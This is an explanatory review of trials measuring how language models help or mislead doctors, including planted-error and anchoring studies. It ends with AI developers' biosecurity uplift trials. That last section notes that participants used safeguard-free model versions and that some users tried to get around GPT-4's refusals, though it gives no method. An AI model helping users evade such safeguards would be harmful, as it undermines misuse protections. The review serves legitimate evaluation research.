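| Complementarity gain | about −14 points | −0.9 points (−9.0 to 7.2) |
| Change in time per case with GPT-4 | −82 seconds (−195 to 31) | +119 seconds (17 to 221) |

Neither trial demonstrated complementarity. In the treatment trial, the assisted doctors could have been anywhere from 7 points better than the model to 9 points worse, so "matched" means only that the researchers couldn't detect a difference. Assistance appears to have closed about 89% of the gap between unassisted doctors and GPT-4 (6.5 of 7.3 points), but that figure is also uncertain because the true gap might be close to zero.

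The model also had an advantage in the treatment trial. In the supplement's example, GPT-4 received both stages of the case and all the questions in a single prompt, so unlike the doctors, it could use later developments when answering the earlier questions. This may have raised the AI-alone score a little, although GPT-4's cautious answers to the sample case don't suggest that it used the extra information much.

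Doctors with the chatbot took longer over treatment decisions, averaging 802 seconds per case compared with 690 for doctors without it. The extra time explains little of their gain, which was still 5.4 points after the researchers adjusted for time.

### Why GPT-4 seemed to help with treatment but not diagnosis

The difference between the trials may be partly or wholly due to chance. The uplifts differ by 4.5 points, and combining the uncertainty of the two estimates gives an interval of about −3 to 12 points, assuming a point is worth the same on both scoring schemes. A true uplift of 4 points in both trials would be compatible with both results. The difference in complementarity looks larger, but it depends on two AI-alone scores, one from six cases and the other from five, and its interval very likely also includes zero.

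If the contrast is real, it could be explained by differences in the task, the information available, the scoring or the way doctors interacted with the model, according to a 2026 review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Nobody has tested these explanations by assigning doctors at random to different tasks or scoring schemes. The two trials include only partial checks of them.

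#### Task

The treatment trial contains some evidence against the idea that chatbots are simply more useful for planning treatment than for diagnosis. Part of each doctor's work in that trial was diagnostic, such as listing the possible causes of a lump in the lung. The assisted doctors scored 12.1 points higher than the control group on these diagnostic questions (3.1 to 21.0) and 6.1 points higher on questions about treatment (2.5 to 9.7). However, there were few diagnostic questions, and the interval for them is wide.

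A narrower explanation may still hold, that the chatbot helps most when doctors can add its suggestions to what they already think. A doctor can add a thyroid test or a bleeding-risk score to a treatment plan without giving anything up, whereas accepting a new diagnosis may mean abandoning an old one. This is a guess, and one difficulty is that most points in the diagnosis trial were also for adding things, namely findings for and against each possible diagnosis.

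#### Scoring

Scoring is the best-supported explanation, at least for the size of the gain in the treatment trial. Doctors earned points for each acceptable item and lost none for wrong or unnecessary ones, so longer answers tended to score higher, by about 0.3 points per 100 characters. When Goh and colleagues adjusted for length, the gain fell from 6.5 to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). Adjusting for both length and time reduced it to 3.3 points (0.4 to 6.1).

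The adjusted figure may understate the benefit of GPT-4. If a GPT-4 suggestion led a doctor to add a relevant test, the answer became both longer and better, and adjusting for length removes some of that improvement along with any padding. The adjustments were also not part of the original plan. Up to half of the measured gain could come from saying more, and some of what the doctors added was probably useful.

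Because a longer answer can include harmful advice without losing points, the researchers also rated the responses for harm. They judged 4.2% of assisted responses and 2.9% of unaided ones highly likely to cause harm, and 8.5% and 11.4%, respectively, moderately likely. Similar shares of responses had the potential to cause severe harm, 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. These ratings don't suggest that GPT-4 made the doctors' plans much safer or more dangerous.

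Scoring is a less convincing explanation for the lack of improvement in diagnosis. Unaided doctors scored 74%, which left them less room to improve than those in the treatment trial, who scored 36%. But GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same grid, so doctors still had plenty of room to improve.

#### Prompting skill

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors in the diagnosis trial may have prompted GPT-4 badly. The researchers' prompt included the full case, the questions and detailed instructions, while a busy doctor might type in a few symptoms and ask for possible causes. This could explain why the assisted doctors scored so far below the model.

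The trial is only a weak test of this explanation. Doctors who used chatbots more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it (−7 to 16), while those with less chatbot experience scored half a point lower (−8 to 7). The direction fits the explanation, but the trial's two groups included only 21 experienced users, who may have differed from the others in ways besides prompting.

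Prompting skill also does little to explain why doctors matched the model's score in the treatment trial but couldn't use the model well in the diagnosis trial. The doctors in the treatment trial had only basic instruction, and 24% of them used chatbots every week, compared with 16% in the diagnosis trial. That difference seems too small to account for the results.

Other researchers have since run a randomised trial of 60 doctors who had all received training in AI, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. A trial of this design can measure how much a model helps trained doctors, but without an untrained group it can't show how much of that help is due to the training. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the researchers instead built a version of GPT-4 with instructions for collaborating on a diagnosis, so that less depended on the doctor's prompts.

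#### Willingness to change one's mind

Doctors may also have seen the right answer and rejected it, which would be underreliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists this among the proposed explanations for the diagnosis trial's results, along with anchoring (sticking to a first impression) and poor prompting. According to the review, the trial did not test any of these explanations.

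Neither of Goh's trials recorded what doctors thought before they consulted GPT-4, so we can't count how often they kept a wrong answer or gave up a right one. We also can't calculate r and o, because the trials gave partial credit. Trials that control whether the doctor or the model answers first provide more direct evidence on this.

The chat logs that Goh and colleagues saved in the diagnosis trial might still resolve part of the question. All 22 doctors whose logs survived had used the model. Researchers could check how often GPT-4 had suggested the correct diagnosis in the chat when the doctor's final diagnosis was wrong. If it usually had, the doctors were rejecting good advice; otherwise, their prompts were the more likely problem.

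### o1 and the emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues tested a more recent model in a study published in *Science* in April 2026. They gave six kinds of clinical task to OpenAI's o1 series, whose preview version came out in September 2024. They report that the model outperformed a baseline of hundreds of doctors, almost all of whom had taken part in earlier studies.

| Task | Cases | Doctors in the comparison | Newly collected? |
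|---|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 143, of which 101 had doctors' scores | Participants in an earlier study | No |
| Written reasoning on teaching cases | 20 | Attendings and residents in an earlier study | No |
| Treatment decisions | 5 | The 92 doctors in Goh's treatment trial | No |
| Diagnosis | 6 | The 50 doctors in Goh's diagnosis trial | No |
| Estimating the probability of disease | 5 | 553 practitioners in a 2021 study, 61 of them not doctors | No |
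| Emergency patients | 76 | 2 attendings in internal medicine | Yes |

The new baseline is therefore two people. They faced the most realistic task, however, and the researchers graded them alongside the model.

For the emergency experiment, the researchers randomly selected patients whom Beth Israel Deaconess had admitted from its emergency room over two weeks. They took the text of each patient's record at three points: on arrival, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is; after an emergency doctor's examination; and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Using only this text, o1 and the two attendings each listed up to five possible diagnoses.

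An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), explains how the researchers hid the source of each list. To keep graders from recognizing the author by style, software reduced every answer to a plain ranking and a language model spelled out the abbreviations. Two other attendings, who had worked out the final diagnoses from the complete records, then graded the lists. When asked for the source, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

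| Lists with the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, o1 was 12 percentage points ahead of the better doctor, or nine patients out of 76. At admission it led by two patients, while the two doctors were seven patients apart. With only two doctors, the result depends heavily on who they were. Both specialized in internal medicine, and emergency physicians might have done better with the sparse information available on arrival.

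"AI alone" needs qualification here too, because the records from the two later stages included the emergency doctor's reasoning and then the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. At those stages, o1 and the two attendings were all building on other doctors' diagnostic work. Only the first stage comes close to showing what the model could do by itself, and even there a nurse had examined the patient and recorded a presumptive diagnosis.

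Gustavo Carneiro, who works on AI at the University of Surrey, objected to the press release's claim that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he pointed out that the task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to make real-time decisions or manage patients. Brodeur and colleagues themselves call the experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about what to do next.

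The experiment had no assisted condition, so it can't tell us whether the attendings would have done better with o1.

### What o1 does to the GPT-4 results

For the cases from Goh's two trials, the Science study includes doctors who used a chatbot, but that chatbot was GPT-4, not o1. On the six diagnosis cases, the preview version of o1 scored a median of 97%, compared with 92% for GPT-4. o1's estimated lead over the doctors with GPT-4 was 18.6 points, but the interval ran from −2.0 to 39.3, so the difference is not statistically significant.

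On the five treatment cases, o1-preview scored 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4. It scored 41.9 points higher than doctors using GPT-4 (31.8 to 52.0) and 48.4 points higher than doctors without it (38.3 to 58.5). The finding that assisted doctors matched the model therefore applies only to GPT-4. Unaided doctors had a median score of 34%, so they would need to gain about 55 points to match o1-preview, more than eight times the gain Goh and colleagues measured. Nobody has published doctors' scores on these cases when using o1.

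Some of that 47-point jump between models may come from the scoring. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by a critic who writes as allenlimd, describes a question from the treatment cases about unexplained weight loss that offers 19 points across 22 items. A scan of the abdomen earns 1 point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. Ordering unnecessary tests loses no points, so a model that lists everything will do well.

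This criticism is plausible given what Goh and colleagues found about length. GPT-4's answers to the sample case were shorter than those of the doctor who scored 21 out of 23, while allenlimd reports that o1-preview wrote far more than doctors do. Without an adjustment for length like the one in the treatment trial, we can't say how much of o1-preview's lead comes from better judgement.

For the treatment and diagnosis tasks, the doctors in the older studies worked on the same cases and were scored with the same lists, so the critic is wrong to say that the cases were different. The graders were partly different, though, and they scored o1-preview's answers separately, whereas in Goh's trials GPT-4's answers were mixed in with the doctors'. That is a real weakness when graders have to judge whether a free-text answer deserves a point, but it seems unlikely to account for 47 points.

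### The average across studies

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 15 studies published between January 2020 and June 2025, covering 498 doctors and 7,274 case evaluations. Doctors with a language model were more accurate than doctors without one by 0.20 standard deviations (interval 0.12 to 0.29).

An effect of 0.20 would move a doctor from the middle of the unaided group to about the 58th percentile. In both of Goh's trials, where the standard deviation was about 16 points, it would be a gain of roughly 3 points. That is small, well under half of the 0.53 effect that Vaccaro and colleagues found for people using generative AI across all kinds of task. Given the studies' dates, most of the models must also be older than o1, so the 0.20 figure is better evidence about past chatbots than present ones.

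The interval from 0.12 to 0.29 shows the uncertainty in the average effect across the studies. The effects in individual studies can vary much more widely. On the same scale, the uplift was about 0.12 in Goh's diagnosis trial and about 0.40 in the treatment trial, which did not measure diagnosis. Both trials' intervals include 0.20, so these two results alone give no strong reason to think that the true effects differ.

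For other outcomes, the studies seem to disagree by more than chance. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the time clinicians needed. Assisted clinicians took 0.4 minutes longer on average, with an interval from about 4 minutes faster to 5 minutes slower. About 70% of the variation between the studies reflected real differences rather than chance, although three studies are too few to estimate that share well. Goh's trials also disagree, with assisted doctors apparently faster at diagnosis and slower at treatment decisions.

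In the studies that had all three conditions, Wang and colleagues found that clinicians with a model did not always beat the model alone. They also found that models improved the quality of clinical documents, but that factual errors remained common, at roughly 26% to 36%.

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a more recent randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Doctors who used it on rheumatology cases were no more accurate than those who didn't, but they needed less time for each case.

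## Who answers first, and what happens when the AI is wrong

Goh and colleagues let doctors use GPT-4 whenever they liked, so we don't know which doctors read its answer before forming their own. The order could matter because of anchoring, the tendency of an early answer to pull later judgement towards it. A doctor who sees the model's diagnosis first may stop looking for alternatives, and one who has already written down their own diagnosis may be slow to change it. Anchoring on the model's answer does harm when the model is wrong, but helps when the model is right and the doctor would have been wrong.

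### A trial that fixed the order

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) tested both orders on 70 US doctors (39 residents and 31 attendings), nearly all of them in internal medicine. The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and used the six cases, scoring grid and one-hour limit from Goh's diagnosis trial. The researchers used GPT-4 without retraining it and gave it a long set of standing instructions to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and then discuss the case.

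In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the chatbot and saw its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answer. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors first answered using conventional resources such as UpToDate, PubMed or Google. They then pasted the case and their answer into the chatbot, read its analysis, and revised or kept their answer.

The model combined the two opinions in a table of candidate diagnoses. For each diagnosis, it showed whether the doctor, the model or both had proposed it, and gave a short critique with the evidence for and against. The AI-second group saw the table straight after the model's analysis, except in the 10% of their cases where the model left it out. The table was optional for the AI-first group. Doctors in both groups could then question the model before giving a final answer.

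The unaided score comes from the first answers of the AI-second group, because the study had no separate control group. The AI-alone score comes from 30 of the analyses that GPT-4 gave to the AI-first group, five for each case.

| | Mean score | Uplift (95% interval) | Distance from GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own first answers | 75% | | −12 points |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) | −5 points |
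| AI first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) | −2 points |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% | | |

Both workflows helped, and neither beat the model alone. The shortfalls of 2 and 5 points were not statistically significant, so the assisted doctors may have been as good as GPT-4 or a little worse. (The paper's abstract gives GPT-4 90%, which seems to be its median score rather than its mean.)

The two orders produced similar results. The AI-first group scored 3.0 percentage points higher (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which make up 4 of the 19 points on the scoring grid, the AI-first group was 8.9 percentage points ahead (1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated before hospitals redesign their software around it.

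Everett and colleagues credit their instructions and workflow for the improvement over Goh's trial, because unaided doctors and GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to the plain chatbot or the customised one. Everett's participants also had more practice with generative AI, since 8% had never used it, compared with 32% of Goh's. The two results are also compatible, because a true uplift of 7 points would fit both.

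Part of the uplift in the AI-second group may not come from the AI. Some of these doctors would probably have improved their answers just by looking at them again. They may also have put less effort into a first answer they expected to revise. A group that revised its answers without a model would have shown how large these effects were. The AI-first result avoids this problem because it compares different people, but it is based on only 27 doctors.

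### What a first answer records

Doctors in the AI-second group answered once before consulting the model, so their changes for better and for worse can be counted, which was not possible in Goh's trials. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they raised their score afterward in 52 of 146 cases, gaining 102 points in total, and lowered it in 12, losing 13 points. Consulting a model can lead a doctor to abandon a good answer, but the gains here clearly outweighed the losses.

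When answers are simply right or wrong, a first answer also shows what lies behind r, the rate of correct final answers where the model is right. Some of those answers the person already had, and others they had to adopt from the model. Let a be the share of the model's correct answers that the person also gave at first, k the rate at which they keep those, and s the rate at which they switch to the model's correct answer when their own was wrong. Then

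r = a·k + (1 − a)·s

If an expert's a is 70% and they never abandon a correct answer, their r will be 73% even if s is only 10%. That r looks respectable even though the expert ignored nine out of ten chances to learn from the model.

Experts can be reluctant to accept an AI's correct advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper et al., 2025) studied dermatologists who saw an AI's advice after making their own decision. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of them (10%). In 569 cases the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 (86%). The dermatologists gained 139 correct answers and lost 82, a net gain of 57. If they had followed the AI every time in these cases, the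 net gain would have been 815. Measuring only how often they resisted bad advice would make their use of the AI look better than it was.

If experts don't answer before seeing the AI's answer, their own mistakes can look like copied ones. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI system suggested diagnoses while doctors were talking to simulated patients. The doctors' errors matched the AI's wrong suggestions in 56.9% of cases when they could see the suggestions and in 40.4% when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some cases mislead doctors and models in the same way, and a study that showed every doctor the suggestions would have counted all of these shared errors as overreliance.

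Asking people for a first answer, however, can change how they treat the AI's advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an older kind of AI tool, which gave its findings either at the start or after the radiologist had made a provisional decision. Radiologists who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and found its advice less useful. The before-and-after design therefore records overreliance more accurately, but it probably also reduces overreliance and increases underreliance. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used this design with 372 Danish family doctors, who decided on diagnosis and treatment for urinary infections before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. Results from such studies may not apply to a doctor who opens a chatbot before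 thinking about the case.

A language model can also anchor on the doctor's answers. In Everett's trial, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case before considering what the doctor had written. They checked 29 cases from each group. In the AI-second group, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the model had seen only the case, its analysis included all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

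This weakens the second opinion as a check, because a doctor with a wrong diagnosis may find it on the model's list and feel reassured. It also complicates comparisons with the AI-alone score of 87%, which describes the advice that the AI-first group received. The AI-second group received different advice, possibly worse. The software could fix this by sending the model only the case at first, then adding the doctor's answer after the model has finished its own analysis.

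### Wrong advice for doctors trained to use AI

A good model makes too few mistakes in six cases to measure how doctors respond to them, so researchers can plant errors in its advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

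Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and detectable by trained doctors. The other 22 doctors, the control group, saw recommendations without errors, so no group worked without AI.

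The control group averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the loss was 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) averaged over all six cases. Only three of the cases contained errors, so the loss on a case with bad advice was probably nearer 28 points.

The trial also scored each doctor's top diagnosis as right or wrong, so we can roughly estimate o, the rate of correct final answers where the model is wrong. The control group, which had good advice throughout, got 90.5% right, so r, the rate where the model is right, is about 90.5%. The other group got 76.1% right. If those doctors did equally well on their three cases with good advice, 76.1% is the average of 90.5% and o, so o is about 62%. Using the trial's adjusted difference of 18.3 points instead gives about 54%.

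Even when wrong advice was available, the doctors reached the right diagnosis more than half the time. But the estimate includes doctors who never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Those who read the wrong recommendations may have done considerably worse than 54%.

The 14-point difference comes from comparing doctors who got some bad advice with doctors who got only good advice, so it includes the lost benefit of good advice as well as any harm from the bad advice. Suppose these doctors would have found the right diagnosis in 60% of the cases by themselves. Then an o of about 60% would mean that the bad advice did no harm. If they would have found it in 80%, the same o would mean that the bad advice lowered their accuracy on the flawed cases by about 20 points. The trial had no unaided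 group, so it can't distinguish these possibilities or show that doctors with an unreliable chatbot do worse than doctors without one.

### Experience as a protection

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar experiment with a simulated AI that was not a chatbot. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

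| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions (r) | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions (o) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to r but more than doubled o. When 70% of the suggestions are right, as in the last 40 mammograms, these rates give an overall score of about 62% for the least experienced readers and 71% for the most experienced. Only the most experienced group would have matched the simulated AI's 70%.

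The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. Incorrect advice often made diagnoses worse, but experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it. By contrast, participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones. Self-confidence could also explain why the dermatologists ignored so much good advice.

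### When outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors often learn later how a patient fared, so they should be able to spot a bad AI system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 people on the survey platform Prolific who said they were practising doctors. The AI was fictitious and only attached labels to patients.

Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The participant decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless, because both groups had the same chance of recovery. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

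| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

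Participants followed the labels in both experiments and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, they withheld a useful drug from many patients who would have benefited. In the second, they concluded that a useless drug worked.

Working out what the participants saw helps explain the first result. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. Acting on the AI's wrong labels produced outcomes that seemed to confirm them. The evidence against the labels was available, but following the AI made it hard to find. A participant had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients, and the average participant left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

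The labels in the second experiment explain only the 20-point gap between the two ratings, not the whole error. Vinas and colleagues note that people tend to overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway. No participants worked without labels. The effect may not be specific to AI. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that the researchers had not presented as an AI's work.

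Doctors also had no patient histories and no description of how the AI worked, so the experiments differed greatly from clinical practice. In the first experiment, neither the participants' attitudes to AI nor their rating of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug, which suggests that asking experts whether they trust an AI is a poor substitute for observing how they use its advice.

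These designs differ in which parts of r and o they can estimate:

| Design | Example | What researchers can estimate | What they can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first | Everett's AI-first group | r and o, if answers are right or wrong and the AI makes enough errors | What the same person would have answered alone |
| Own answer first | Dermatologists | r and o, and how often people keep or change their own answers | How people behave when they haven't committed themselves |
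| Planted errors against error-free advice | AI-trained doctors | r from the error-free group, and o for the planted errors | Whether bad advice is worse than none |
| Worthless labels throughout | Vinas's experiments | How strongly wrong advice pulls judgement | r, because there is no correct advice |

Another weakness of using planted errors to estimate o is that a person wrote them, so they may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own mistakes. Three designs use a model's real errors or a simulated system's errors instead, but the simulated errors may have the same problem because a person also designed the simulation.

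### Training and better interfaces

The argument for training is that people who know how language models fail will check the right things. The trial in Pakistan shows that wrong AI answers can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. But it had no untrained group, so we can't say whether the 14-point loss would have been larger without the course. The earlier trial of 60 AI-trained doctors also had no untrained group. Training may well reduce overreliance, but neither trial tested whether it does.

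The evidence for interface design is better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors, but this time all the doctors received them. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a traffic light. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

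The traffic light is promising because it varies from case to case, so unlike a general warning, it can show a doctor which cases need a closer look. But testing it on planted errors favors the method. Three other models may easily spot a mistake that a person inserted into a good answer, but if they shared a mistake that ChatGPT made naturally, the light would be green. The abstract also gives no separate scores for sound and flawed recommendations, so the doctors may have rejected some good advice along with the bad.

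The way a model presents its answer also affects how often people accept it when it is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations*, a radiology study, doctors followed wrong diagnoses far more often when the model listed several possible diagnoses than when it gave a standard answer or reasoned step by step. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment with 308 people who were not chosen for expertise. Explanations made them more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

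Many measures that make people more sceptical of AI advice lead them to accept less of it, whether it is right or wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a test of three interventions for users of language models. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after poor decisions. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people could choose whether to ask for the AI's advice. Those who didn't ask did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right, so overall accuracy did not clearly change.

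Overriding the AI more often helps only if people can tell when it is wrong. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those. Since the AI was right in 75% of all trials, overriding it at random would have rejected correct advice 75% of the time, so participants did only slightly better than chance.

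Whether a measure that encourages scepticism improves accuracy therefore depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a measure raises o by 20 points and lowers r by 5. If half the model's answers are wrong, as in the trials with planted errors, accuracy would rise by 7.5 points, almost exactly the gain from the traffic light. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the two effects would cancel, and with one that is right 96% of the time, accuracy would fall by 4 points. Even if the traffic light did not lower r at all, its gain when half the advice was wrong would correspond to a rise in o of about 15 points. With the 96% model, that rise would add only 0.6 points to accuracy.

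## Biologists with AI in the developers' own safety trials

AI developers run trials of experts with and without a model, mainly to learn whether the model could help someone misuse biology. They use the results to help decide which safeguards a model needs and who may use it. Participants usually get a long planning task rather than exam questions or patient cases, and graders mark the written plan against a list of required points. The developers publish the designs and scores but very little about the tasks, because the content is sensitive.

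Most participants have doctorates in biology but no background in weapons or biodefence. They count as experts by training, although Anthropic sometimes calls such people non-experts because the task is outside their specialty.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the first large trial of this kind, which is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4. The participants were 50 experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The experts got a research version of GPT-4 that answered sensitive questions directly, while the students got the standard version, which sometimes refused.

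Everyone completed five written tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. The experts took a median of three hours, and only 2 of the 100 participants ran out of time. Under OpenAI's rules, anyone in the internet-only group who used generative AI, including the AI features of search engines, would be disqualified. A supervisor watched the experts' screens.

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. One of its virologists scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert confirmed the scores.

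| Measure | Experts with GPT-4 | Students with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1–10) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (1–10) | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation (1–10) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time taken | No evidence of a saving | No evidence of a saving |
| Self-rated difficulty (1–10) | No significant change | No significant change |

A gain of 0.88 is about a tenth of the range of possible scores. Its practical significance is hard to interpret because a participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps. Correcting one early mistake could therefore raise a score by several points, so the average gain could come from a few people who improved a lot or from many who improved slightly.

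The gain in completeness may partly reflect longer answers, as in Goh's treatment trial. OpenAI points out that models produce a lot of text, while people searching the web don't always record the relevant details they find.

The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so the experts' larger gains don't show that experts benefit more from AI than students do. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. OpenAI also observed that users of the standard version spent considerable time trying to get around its safeguards.

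The study had no AI-alone condition. OpenAI argued that a test of access to information needed human participants, because models often give better information when a person adjusts the prompts and corrects mistakes. Testing this argument for complementarity would have required GPT-4's own answers to the five tasks.

### Was the gain statistically significant?

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. At that threshold, 50 tests would produce two or three false positives on average if the model had no effect. OpenAI tested five measures on five tasks in two cohorts, which makes 50 tests. It then applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted all 50, each result had to meet a threshold of 0.1%, and none did. OpenAI says in a footnote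 that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that this footnote contained the main result. He argued that the correction is meant for searches through many outcomes with no clear hypothesis, whereas this study had an obvious question from the start, namely whether access to a model makes people more accurate.

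Marcus is right that the main question deserved its own test. But a single test fully protects against false alarms only if researchers choose it before they see the data, and OpenAI doesn't report having done so. Marcus himself calls for a larger follow-up with one test registered in advance. The Bonferroni correction also makes missed effects more likely, which counts against it here because OpenAI itself warns that missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm when assessing danger.

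Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He compares the GPT-4 group doing better on all five tasks to five coin flips landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it would probably have led on most of them anyway. He also points to one task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, the same five experts would have reached that score in either group, and random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

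His complaint about sample size is stronger. With 25 people in each group and OpenAI's type of test, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations at the ordinary significance threshold. For the same chance of detection at the 0.1% threshold, the effect would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations. OpenAI's study would therefore probably have missed an effect the size of Feuerriegel's average for doctors (0.20) or even Vaccaro's for generative AI (0.53).

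The study therefore gives moderate evidence that GPT-4 helped experts, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. OpenAI's own summary, "at most a mild uplift", states the upper limit too confidently. A forum post titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* makes a larger error, since a study this small can't show that there was no effect.

### Anthropic's virology trials

Few other developers published anything similar. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, using either basic internet resources alone or those plus a version of Claude without its usual safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

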